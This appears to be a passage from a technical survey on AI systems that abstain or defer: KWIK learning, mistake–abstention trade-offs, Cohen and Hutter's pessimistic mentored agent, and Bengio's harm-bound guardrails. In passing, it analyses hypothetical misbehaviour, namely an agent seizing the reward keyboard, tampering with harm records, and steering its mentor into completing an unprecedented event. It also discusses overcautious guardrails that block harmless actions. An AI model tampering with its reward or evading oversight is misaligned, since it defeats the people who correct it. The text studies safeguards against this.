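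Assuming that an unknown edge has zero cost is reasonable if the worst outcome is a slow journey. But if the third feature recorded harm to a bystander, the true t might be 1,000, and the agent would discover this by causing the harm. The learner outputs ⊥ in both cases, so the designer has to decide whether the agent should explore the edge, avoid it or ask someone.

### Noisy answers and combined classes

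People's ratings are rarely consistent, so a learner should not discard a hypothesis because of one contrary label. The simplest noisy problem is to estimate the probability p that a biased coin comes up heads. The learner abstains

T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

times, rounded up, and from then on answers with the average of what it saw. To be within 5 percentage points of p with 99 per cent confidence, it needs 1,060 flips. To be within 1 point, it needs 26,492. In the 2016 talk published by MIRI, Taylor applied the same scheme to pictures of cats, where the quantity to learn is the probability that a person would label a given image a cat. Over a thousand labels for one image would be absurd, so a practical learner needs a class in which labels for one image also tell it about others.

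Linear functions of d features have this property. Without noise, the learner abstains at most d times, as in the navigation example. With noise, the bound that Li and colleagues cite is Õ(d³/ε⁴), where ε is the permitted error and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The algorithm fits weights by least squares and abstains unless it has seen enough similar inputs. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reports a much smaller bound, Õ(d/ε²), for an environment that fixes all its inputs in advance. An agent that picks its next movement using what it has just learned violates this condition.

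A designer who is unsure which class contains the true function can combine several. Suppose a robot puts a mug down x centimetres along a table and must predict its owner's annoyance score. The score might be the distance from some preferred spot c, |x − c|, or a linear function of x. The robot abstains at x = 2 and learns that the score is 2, then abstains at x = 8 and learns that it is 4. Only c = 4 fits the distance rule, and only one line passes through both points. At x = 1, the distance rule predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3, so the robot abstains again and discards whichever class was wrong.

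For k classes with bounds B_1 to B_k, Li and colleagues' argument gives at most B_1 + … + B_k + k − 1 abstentions, because each disagreement between classes eliminates at least one of them. Only one of the k classes has to contain the truth, so combining them makes realizability easier to satisfy, though it adds a moderate number of abstentions. They also give a version for noisy labels, which compares the classes' accumulated squared errors.

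### Rules that take too many questions

Some rules are easy to learn with a few mistakes but take an enormous number of abstentions to learn with none. One example is a conjunction, under which a movement is acceptable only if it meets every condition on a list. The robot doesn't know the list, which is some selection from 20 candidates, such as "the mug is upright" and "nobody is within reach". An adversary shows the robot different movements that each meet exactly ten of the 20 conditions, and every one turns out to be unacceptable. When a new one arrives, the list might consist of exactly the ten conditions it meets, which would make it acceptable, or it might include an 11th, which would make it unacceptable. The earlier rejections rule out neither possibility, because each of those movements failed at least one of these ten conditions. The robot must therefore abstain each time, up to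 184,756 times, the number of ways to choose ten conditions out of 20. For n conditions, Li and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(n/2) abstentions, up to a constant factor.

A learner that is allowed mistakes can output "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure. It is wrong only when the movement was acceptable, and it can then cross off its list every condition that the movement failed. Each mistake removes at least one condition, and Li and colleagues show that the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 21 here. Every mistake is a refusal of something harmless. For a robot near people, this would usually be the less harmful kind of error, but the KWIK protocol ends the run after any wrong prediction, including a harmless refusal.

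Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how many abstentions a learner can avoid by accepting a fixed number of mistakes. Their extreme case is a rule that is true of exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that may make no mistakes might have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times before it identifies that input, while one that always answers "no" identifies it after one mistake.

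For a general finite class, their algorithm takes a vote among the hypotheses in V. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. If at least 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority, the learner abstains, and either label then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses. This can happen at most 1,000 times. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, the learner answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, only the minority remains, and ordinary enumeration needs fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 2,000 times in total, compared with up to 999,999 times for a learner that may make no mistakes. Adjusting the threshold along the way improves the bound to about √(2|H|), or 1,414.

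The same arithmetic solves a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With two eggs and n floors, it takes about √(2n) drops. Breaking the first egg corresponds to the learner's one permitted mistake, after which the person dropping the eggs has to go up one floor at a time. With k mistakes allowed, the learner's bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

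| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000, or 1,414 with the adjusted threshold |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

This approach has two limitations for reward learning. Sayedi and colleagues' learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it gave an answer, so someone has to check all its work. The vote also does not depend on how harmful a mistake would be. The adversary decides which case the learner gets wrong, so even one permitted mistake may be too many for a system whose errors can be fatal.

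A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the trade-off. If two surviving hypotheses disagree about a case, either could be the true one, so any guess could be wrong. Balsubramani presents this argument for a learner that gets m random labelled examples first and no labels afterwards. Answering only when V is unanimous is then the best any learner can do if it must be certain to make no mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of cases on which it abstains is at most

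(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

By this bound, keeping abstentions to 5 per cent takes about 14,000 examples for 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure. With the same class and chance of failure, 231 examples were enough to eliminate every papaya rule with an error rate above 5 per cent, so certainty about each answer takes far more examples than a low error rate.

For some infinite classes, the unanimous learner almost always abstains, even though the true hypothesis is in the class. Balsubramani describes a case in which the positive examples lie along one curved arc, the negative examples lie along another, and the hypotheses are straight lines. Some line separates the arcs perfectly, but however many examples the learner sees, the lines that fit them still disagree about almost every other point on the arcs.

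### Early experiments

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) tried unanimity on questions about US geography. Their system translates a question into a database query by learning which query terms each word contributes. If its training data includes translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first from the second and adding the third. The system uses the same algebra as the navigation example and answers only when such a combination exists. Infinitely many mappings may fit the training data, but Khani and colleagues prove that two suitably random ones are enough to test for unanimity. If the two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

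The system was trained on 600 questions from GeoQuery, a standard collection, and tested on the other 280. It produced a complete query for 59 per cent of the test questions, and all of those queries were correct. The best system of the time had 91.1 per cent precision and recall, but it could not guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

The theorem did not guarantee the perfect score, since Khani and colleagues acknowledge that real questions violated their model's assumptions. To bring the data closer to the model, they used pairs of neighbouring words as inputs, because "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, and no mapping from single words could fit both. They also removed training examples that the best-fitting mapping could not reproduce exactly. The perfect score covers only about 165 answers (59 per cent of 280), and a run of 165 without an error is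 compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to 1.8 per cent.

Khani and colleagues also considered training on answers alone, which produces ambiguities like the one in the tank parable. For example, 44825 is the area of Ohio in square miles, but also the zip code of Chatfield. A learner that sees only the number should keep both interpretations until another example distinguishes them.

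A few years earlier, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, had used KWIK learners in agents that can also watch a teacher perform the task. In one test, set in a simulated world of blocks, the agent had to learn each action's preconditions, which were conjunctions of three or four conditions, and how often the action worked when they held. An agent that used only KWIK learning never received a demonstration and spent its time trying combinations of conditions. An agent that used only mistake-bound learning, in which the learner always answers and has a provable limit on its errors, kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes. The agent that combined the two usually needed a single demonstration to learn the preconditions, and it learned the success rates by itself.

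As in the navigation example, these agents explore when their answer is "I don't know", planning as if an unfamiliar action led to the highest possible reward. The teacher steps in only when the agent expects to do clearly worse than the teacher would, so an overconfident agent is left to learn from its own mistakes.

### Ordinary cases mixed with hostile ones

KWIK bounds are often so large because the environment may choose every case. In 2024, Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a milder setting, the adversarial injection model. Some cases are random draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts others without telling the learner which is which. Every label is correct and comes from one rule in the class, so the model still assumes realizability. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on the random draws. The difficulty depends on the class's VC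 dimension d, the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. This dimension is 1 for cut-off points on a scale and 4 for the papaya rectangles.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the distribution. For any β > 0, it makes at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes over T rounds and abstains, on average, on at most 2T/β of the random draws. With 10,000 rounds, d = 1 and β = 10,000, that is at most 32 mistakes and an average of at most two unnecessary abstentions. Like Sayedi and colleagues' vote, the algorithm compares how much of the version space each label would leave. It abstains if both would leave a lot, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more, so every mistake shrinks what remains by a constant factor.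 The measure of size is based on how often the surviving hypotheses can label a handful of random cases in every possible way.

A learner that does not know the distribution must do much worse. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that an adversary can force the total of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions to grow at least as fast as √T, even when d = 1. The proof uses a tree in which every fork has many branches and the unknown rule picks out one path from root to leaf. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the learner sees random branches from the next fork on the path, and one branch in 100 continues the path. One block, chosen at random, consists of genuine draws, and the adversary inserted the other 99. Until the right branch turns up, the learner has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong each time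 it says "not on the path". If it abstains instead, the abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of counting against it, because only abstentions in the genuine block count. Either way, its errors total on the order of 100, the square root of the number of rounds.

Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and unnecessary abstentions when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its unnecessary abstentions to the order of d·T^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With α = 1/2, both grow as √T, whereas Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, had reached about T^(3/4). With α = 0, the number of mistakes stays bounded, but the learner may keep abstaining on a fixed share of ordinary cases,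 and for the hardest classes it can't avoid doing so.

These proofs combine the two assumptions that conformal prediction and KWIK learning use separately. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, because the true rule is in the class. The limit on abstentions holds on average, and for the fixed-insertion result it requires only that the ordinary cases be exchangeable. This limit doesn't count abstentions on inserted cases, which suits Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that starts work on a predicted branch of a program and can always wait instead. It is less suitable when a person has to answer a question after each abstention, because inserted cases could add thousands of questions.

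Some recent methods for language models do not use a version space. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learns when to abstain while an adversary picks the questions and the correct answers. After each round, the system receives only partial feedback, such as whether its response was wrong. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models to say "I don't know" by weighting training examples according to how well the model already knows the answer. Its evidence comes from benchmark scores, where a rival method was less accurate on familiar kinds of question and deteriorated substantially on unfamiliar ones.

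## Pessimistic Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Li and colleagues' navigating agent explored by assuming that whatever it didn't know would turn out well. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead judges each plan by the plausible world model in which that plan turns out worst. It also has a mentor, because an agent that expects the worst of every unfamiliar action would never find out that some are safe.

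### The best worst case

At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world model ν gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given the latest action and the whole history h before it. The agent therefore never needs to see the same state twice, and its models can include dangers that appear only after years of ordinary operation.

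Each model in the class starts with a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The result, w(ν | h), is the model's posterior weight. The agent uses these weights to choose a policy:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
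2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. For each policy π, it finds the lowest value V_ν^π(h) that any model in this top set predicts.
4. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

V_ν^π(h) is the average total reward that π would earn if ν were true, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

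Suppose the coffee robot can carry the mug either over the laptop or around it, and has four world models with these invented numbers:

| World model | Posterior weight | Value of going over the laptop | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug never drips | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The mug never drips, and the owner is in a hurry | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The mug drips | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The mug is cracked and will break on the way | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

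With β = 0.8, the top set contains only the two models in which the mug never drips. The worst case is 0.9 for going over the laptop and 0.6 for going around, so the robot goes over. With β = 0.95, the top set also includes the dripping mug. The worst case for going over the laptop drops to 0.1, and the robot goes around. With β = 0.98, all four models are in the set and both plans have a worst case of zero.

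### When the agent asks

The agent also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor's policy, which it updates only on steps when the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one mentor model and one world model from their posteriors. X is the value of the sampled mentor policy in the sampled world, and Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan. Z is a random positive number, such as one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent asks the mentor when X > Y + Z or Y = 0.

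In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. If the robot samples a mentor who would carry the mug over the laptop and a world in which the mug never drips, X is 0.9. The robot then asks the mentor when Z is below 0.3, which has a 15 per cent chance. With β = 0.98, Y is zero and the robot is certain to ask.

A KWIK learner abstains whenever its hypotheses disagree, but Cohen and Hutter's agent may act even when its models disagree sharply, as long as its plan is tolerable in all of them. It usually defers to the mentor because the mentor might get more reward. Danger alone makes it defer only when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

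The planning alone makes this agent impractical. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best worst case by planning ⌈log_γ ε⌉ steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm would have to go through 8^459 possible futures, a number with 415 digits.

### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, two things happen over time: the value of the agent's own policy comes arbitrarily close to the value of the mentor's policy or exceeds it, and the chance that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero.

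Both proofs first show that if the true environment μ has positive prior weight, the models in the top set end up making the same predictions as μ about the consequences of the actions the agent takes. This happens because every model either comes to predict the agent's experience as well as μ does or loses its posterior weight. The models in the top set could still make different predictions about actions the agent never takes.

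Asking the mentor closes this gap. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The posterior weights of the true environment and the true mentor policy both stay above some positive level, so the agent would keep sampling them together, notice the margin, and ask. After it had seen the mentor's policy carried out for enough increasingly long stretches, the predictions of all the models in the top set would agree about the next k steps under that policy, for any chosen k. The agent could then imitate the mentor for k steps without any model predicting a bad result. Because the agent always picks the policy with the best worst case, any remaining advantage for the mentor must come more than k steps later, where discounting reduces it to at most γ^k. As k grows, this falls below any fixed margin, which contradicts the assumption. Once the mentor's policy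 has no noticeable advantage, X rarely exceeds Y + Z, so the agent rarely asks.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. In the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Events without a precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is any set of histories, each ending in an action. "The robot scalds someone" could be one, and the designers don't have to define it or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never makes E happen for the first time by its own action is at least

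1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

The constant c_E is the ratio of prior weights w(μ_E)/w(μ), where μ is the true environment and μ_E is an imaginary world model. The model μ_E is identical to μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, μ_E and μ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same amounts, and μ_E always has c_E times the weight of μ. μ_E may be quite wrong about what follows E, but no observation made before E can count against it.
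2. The models outside the top set weigh less than 1 − β in total. If μ_E weighs more than that, it must be in the top set.
3. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y = 0 and the mentor chooses the action.
4. So the agent can cause E only if the weight of μ_E has fallen to 1 − β or lower, which means that the posterior weight of the truth has fallen to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. It remains to show that such a fall is unlikely.

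The last step uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Here the martingale is 1/w(μ | h), the inverse of the truth's posterior weight. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, its only rival is a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and each has a weight of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. Heads lowers the truth's weight to 0.25/0.70, which raises the inverse to 2.8. Tails raises the weight to 0.25/0.30, which lowers the inverse to 1.2. Because the true coin is fair, both results are equally likely, and the expected next value is (2.8 + 1.2)/2 = 2, the same as the present value.

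The same cancellation works for any class. Suppose the truth has weight w and gives observation x probability p(x), while the weighted average of all the models gives it m(x). After x is observed, the inverse of the truth's weight is m(x)/(w·p(x)). Averaging this over x with the true probabilities p(x) cancels the p(x), and the m(x) add up to 1, so the result is 1/w, the inverse weight before the observation. Doob's inequality then gives the bound, because a positive martingale has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. If the chance were higher, a gambler could profit from a fair game by buying in at the start and selling after a c-fold rise.

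The cancellation requires realizability. The probabilities that generate the data must be those of a model in the class, and that model must have positive prior weight. If its prior weight were zero, the inverse would be infinite from the start and the argument would fail.

### How much pessimism is enough

Suppose the true environment has prior weight w(μ) = 0.01 and μ_E has a tenth of that, so c_E = 0.1. To keep the chance of failure to at most 1 per cent, the designers need (1 − β)/(0.1 × 0.01) ≤ 0.01, so 1 − β can be at most 0.00001 and β must be at least 0.99999. μ_E then stays in the top set as long as the true environment's weight is above 0.0001, a hundredth of its prior weight. The chance that it falls that far is at most 1 per cent.

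A single β covers all events with c_E of at least 0.1. The agent can fail on any of them only if the true model's weight falls to 0.0001, so the failure probabilities don't accumulate across events. The designers therefore don't need a list of catastrophes. However, prior weights must sum to 1, so with w(μ) = 0.01, at most 990 other models can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and c_E must be much smaller for most conceivable events.

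Since c_E · w(μ) equals w(μ_E), the bound depends on the prior weight of one particular false model, μ_E. In a class that contains every program, a common choice is to halve the prior weight for each extra bit of a program's length. If μ_E took 1,000 bits to write, its weight would be about 10^−301, and 1 − β would have to be about 10^−303. Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the mentor act for a long time first and treating the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If this raised the truth's weight to 0.5 with c_E still at 0.1, 1 − β could be as large as 0.0005. More mentoring can't raise the truth's weight to 1, though, because μ_E's weight stays at c_E times the truth's as long as E hasn't happened.

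An agent this pessimistic may not be very useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, since people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain. But with β = 0.99, the bound can't guarantee a failure chance of 1 per cent under any prior, because μ_E would need a weight of 1. In the worked case, the bound is −9, which guarantees nothing. Their arguments for usefulness and safety may therefore apply to different values of β.

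### What has to be in which class

All the theorems assume that the true environment is in the class of world models. The results about value and about asking the mentor also assume that the mentor's policy is in the class of mentor models, but the proof of the safety theorem doesn't use that assumption. An agent with a poor model of its mentor might therefore ask too often or too rarely and still avoid unprecedented events.

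The safety theorem also requires the class of world models to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using every world model that a program can simulate within some limit on time and memory. If μ is within the limit, and checking at each step whether E has happened takes little enough time and memory, a program that runs μ and performs the check is within the limit too. They add that any class would work if it contains ν_E whenever it contains ν.

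A class can contain the true environment but not μ_E. Suppose the coffee robot's class contained the true environment and a few other models that differ from it only in how the mug behaves near the laptop. These models could all assign full reward to swinging the mug past a child, and pessimism would then give the robot no reason to avoid it. Pessimism's protection comes from false models that predict disaster, so a small, accurate class can be less safe than a large one.

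Cohen and Hutter also derive results about particular events, such as the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. If a program within the limit can recognise such actions, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as β approaches 1.

To motivate pessimism, Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning informally, without a proof, to an agent that tampers with its own reward. Suppose an operator types rewards at a keyboard. In one world model the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit all the data so far, as tank type and brightness do in the tank parable. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. If both models are in a pessimistic agent's top set, the agent values seizing the keyboard at no more than the satisfaction model predicts, which is presumably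 little.

### What the theorems leave open

The performance results hold only in the limit. They don't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how many questions it asks in total. An agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop asking. Cohen and Hutter explain that bounds on the total loss are impossible in environments this general because they can contain traps, mistakes from which the agent can't recover. Finite bounds need further assumptions, such as a known similarity between states.

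The theorem does not protect against E once E has happened. μ_E predicts zero reward after E, but Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards always stay above some small positive number, so the first reward after E reduces the weight of μ_E to zero. If a mentor once spills coffee on a laptop and the rewards continue, this model no longer deters the agent from causing another spill. The theorem still applies to "coffee spills on a laptop a second time", which is a new event with its own model, but the constant is different and may be much smaller.

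The agent also cannot distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. The first successful treatment for a disease is as unprecedented as a new kind of accident, and under the theorem, the agent is about equally unlikely to cause either by itself.

The exception for the mentor leaves a subtler gap. In the coin example, let E be the moment when an observer who suspects that the coin favours heads becomes 99 per cent certain of it. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 under the agent, because the agent picks heads too often. For β close to 1, the safety theorem implies that the flip that convinces the observer is very likely one of the mentor's. The agent avoids taking the last step itself but leads the mentor to a position where an ordinary action completes the event. A trustworthy mentor would therefore need to be safe in situations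 the agent creates, as well as those the mentor would have reached alone.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The martingale argument can also be used to check another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use it to design a guardrail that blocks any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that something of this kind is necessary because tests for bad behaviour are useful but not sufficient. Passing a test doesn't guarantee that an agent has no faults.

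Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance that an action causes harm at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 90 per cent. Their average is 9.9 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate, 90 per cent, can't be below the correct member's estimate. In practice, theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail takes the highest estimate among theories with enough posterior weight.

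What counts as enough depends on the data. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory τ* goes to 1, provided it started above zero. The guardrail can then use the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. From some number of observations N onwards,

P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(harm | τ̃).

After N observations, the true theory has more weight than any other. If τ̃ is a different theory, it has less weight than the true theory, but its product of weight and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

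However, nobody knows N. Suppose that, early on, the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and gives a harm probability of 0.9, while a rival has a weight of 0.9 and gives 0.2. Weight times harm probability is 0.09 for the true theory and 0.18 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 0.2 when the real probability is 0.9.

For data that are not independent, such as those an agent generates as it learns, Bengio and colleagues use the martingale again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. They show that this bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1 per cent, its rival gives it 100 per cent, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops from a prior of 0.01 to about 0.0001 and stays there.

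The guardrail therefore considers a set of theories. It ranks them by weight and includes a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and

P(harm | τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) in the set

for every proposed action. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0001.

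This is ten times the largest value of 1 − β in the worked case for the pessimistic agent. The factor of ten is 1/c_E, because the guardrail needs only the true theory in its set, not a false theory that predicts disaster. But the guardrail's theories must include harm as a variable with the right meaning, which the pessimistic agent doesn't need. Bengio and colleagues leave the process for producing information about harm to future work.

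They do consider what happens if a record of harm stands in for harm itself. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, another predicts when someone records it, and the two otherwise agree. As long as the recording works, no data can change the ratio of their weights, so for small enough α both are very likely to be in the set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper. But if the recording ever fails, the data favour the theory about records, and the weight of the theory about harm may drop sharply.

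### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a small problem that satisfies realizability by construction. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms on a machine. Each arm has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and its average reward is the number of features set to 1 that are on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent gives each the same prior weight. Every reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward expected from the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Seeking reward therefore conflicts with avoiding explosions, since the arms with the highest average rewards are the most likely to cause them. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent picks arms at random, favoring those with higher expected rewards.

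A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit C, and the episode ends if it forbids all ten. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true theory | Almost no explosions for small C, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | Average over the posterior | No explosions for small C, frequent ones for larger C |
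| Independent-data bound | Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, with few explosions and little reward |
| General bound | Worst theory in the set fixed by α | Very cautious for small α, frequent explosions for α near 1 |

Even the cheating guardrail failed often at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. If every action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 5 per cent would take a limit of about 0.2 per cent per step.

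With 1,024 equally likely lists, α must be below about 0.0001 for the theorem to guarantee at least a 90 per cent chance of no underestimate. At values that small, the general bound protected the agent mainly by rejecting nearly every arm. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. In a separate test without rejections or explosions, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, so its good overall record came from the less dangerous arms.

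Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems. A simple theory that treats harmless actions as harmful can fit any amount of data, and the bound does not limit how much such a theory hampers the agent. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. They would also like bounds that use partial explanations, which might remove the need for positive prior weight on one complete and correct model of the world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of the bound without already assuming what the bound was supposed to establish. Realizability is a clear example, because the guardrail cannot check whether the true theory is in its class.

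### From worst cases to an honest predictor

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published the reviewed version of the harm-bound paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. By then the research had become part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases the system's caution on a posterior over theories. The system would favour theories that are simple and fit the data, and keep several competing ones to avoid overconfidence.

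*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal in detail. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it learns about the world and not just about what people say. Its training must never reward a prediction for the effects the prediction has after release. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining such a Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

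The Predictor also has a guardrail that, before releasing an answer, compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. If answering raises the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about 0.69. The guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability, which approximates an average over theories, and no longer searches for the worst plausible theory. In the committee example, it would start from the 9.9 per cent average and would protect against the minority view only if the threshold were low enough.

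The main theorem of the 2026 paper also differs in kind, because it bounds the probability of having a dangerous Predictor at any point in training. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. The probability is at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

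Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because R could be nearer 1 per cent if one misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly, and that they have not formally shown R to be small for any specific scenario.

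The 2026 paper still explicitly requires realizability, but the requirement has a different role. The model class must contain at least one correct causal model. The paper supports this by arguing that language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. However, a correct model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly, and expressing every known model doesn't show that the class contains one that does. The paper also requires future events to follow mechanisms that already operated in the past.

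The algebra behind C · R measures danger by the posterior's predictions and doesn't involve the true environment, so the inequality would hold even if every theory in the class were wrong. In that case, the posterior might fail to identify a hazard, and a Predictor that copied it perfectly would still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken if the class is misspecified, and that their theorems don't establish whether it identifies the relevant hazards.

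## What happens when the truth is outside the class

The proofs about know-what-it-knows (KWIK) learners and cautious Bayesian agents both assume that the truth is in the hypothesis class. For the KWIK learner, this ensures that the version space always contains the true hypothesis, so a unanimous answer must be right. For the Bayesian agent, it means the true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. If the truth is not in the class, both algorithms still run normally, but they can give confident wrong answers without asking anyone.

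### An edge with a hidden feature

In the navigation problem that Li and colleagues used to motivate KWIK learning, the agent learned the weights [1, 2, 0] and could then compute the cost of any edge. Suppose each edge also has a fourth feature, x4, which the agent can't observe, and the true cost is x4 + 2·x2. x4 happens to equal x1 on every edge in the training network, so the costs there are the same as before.

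| What the learner sees | Hidden x4 | True cost | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | 1 | 3 | abstains, observes 3 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | abstains, observes 1 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 0 | abstains, observes 0 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0 | 0 | answers 1 |
| [0, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | answers 0 |

After three observations, only the weights [1, 2, 0] remain in the version space, so the learner has no disagreement left to detect. It then encounters an edge with the same first three features, [1, 0, 0], as one it already knows, but x4 is now 0. It predicts a cost of 1, but the true cost is 0. No function in this class can express the true cost, because a function of only the first three features can't give [1, 0, 0] a cost of both 1 and 0.

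The learner gets labels only when it abstains, and it has now used all three of the abstentions that three features allow. This limit holds even without realizability, so the learner will get no more labels that could correct its mistake.

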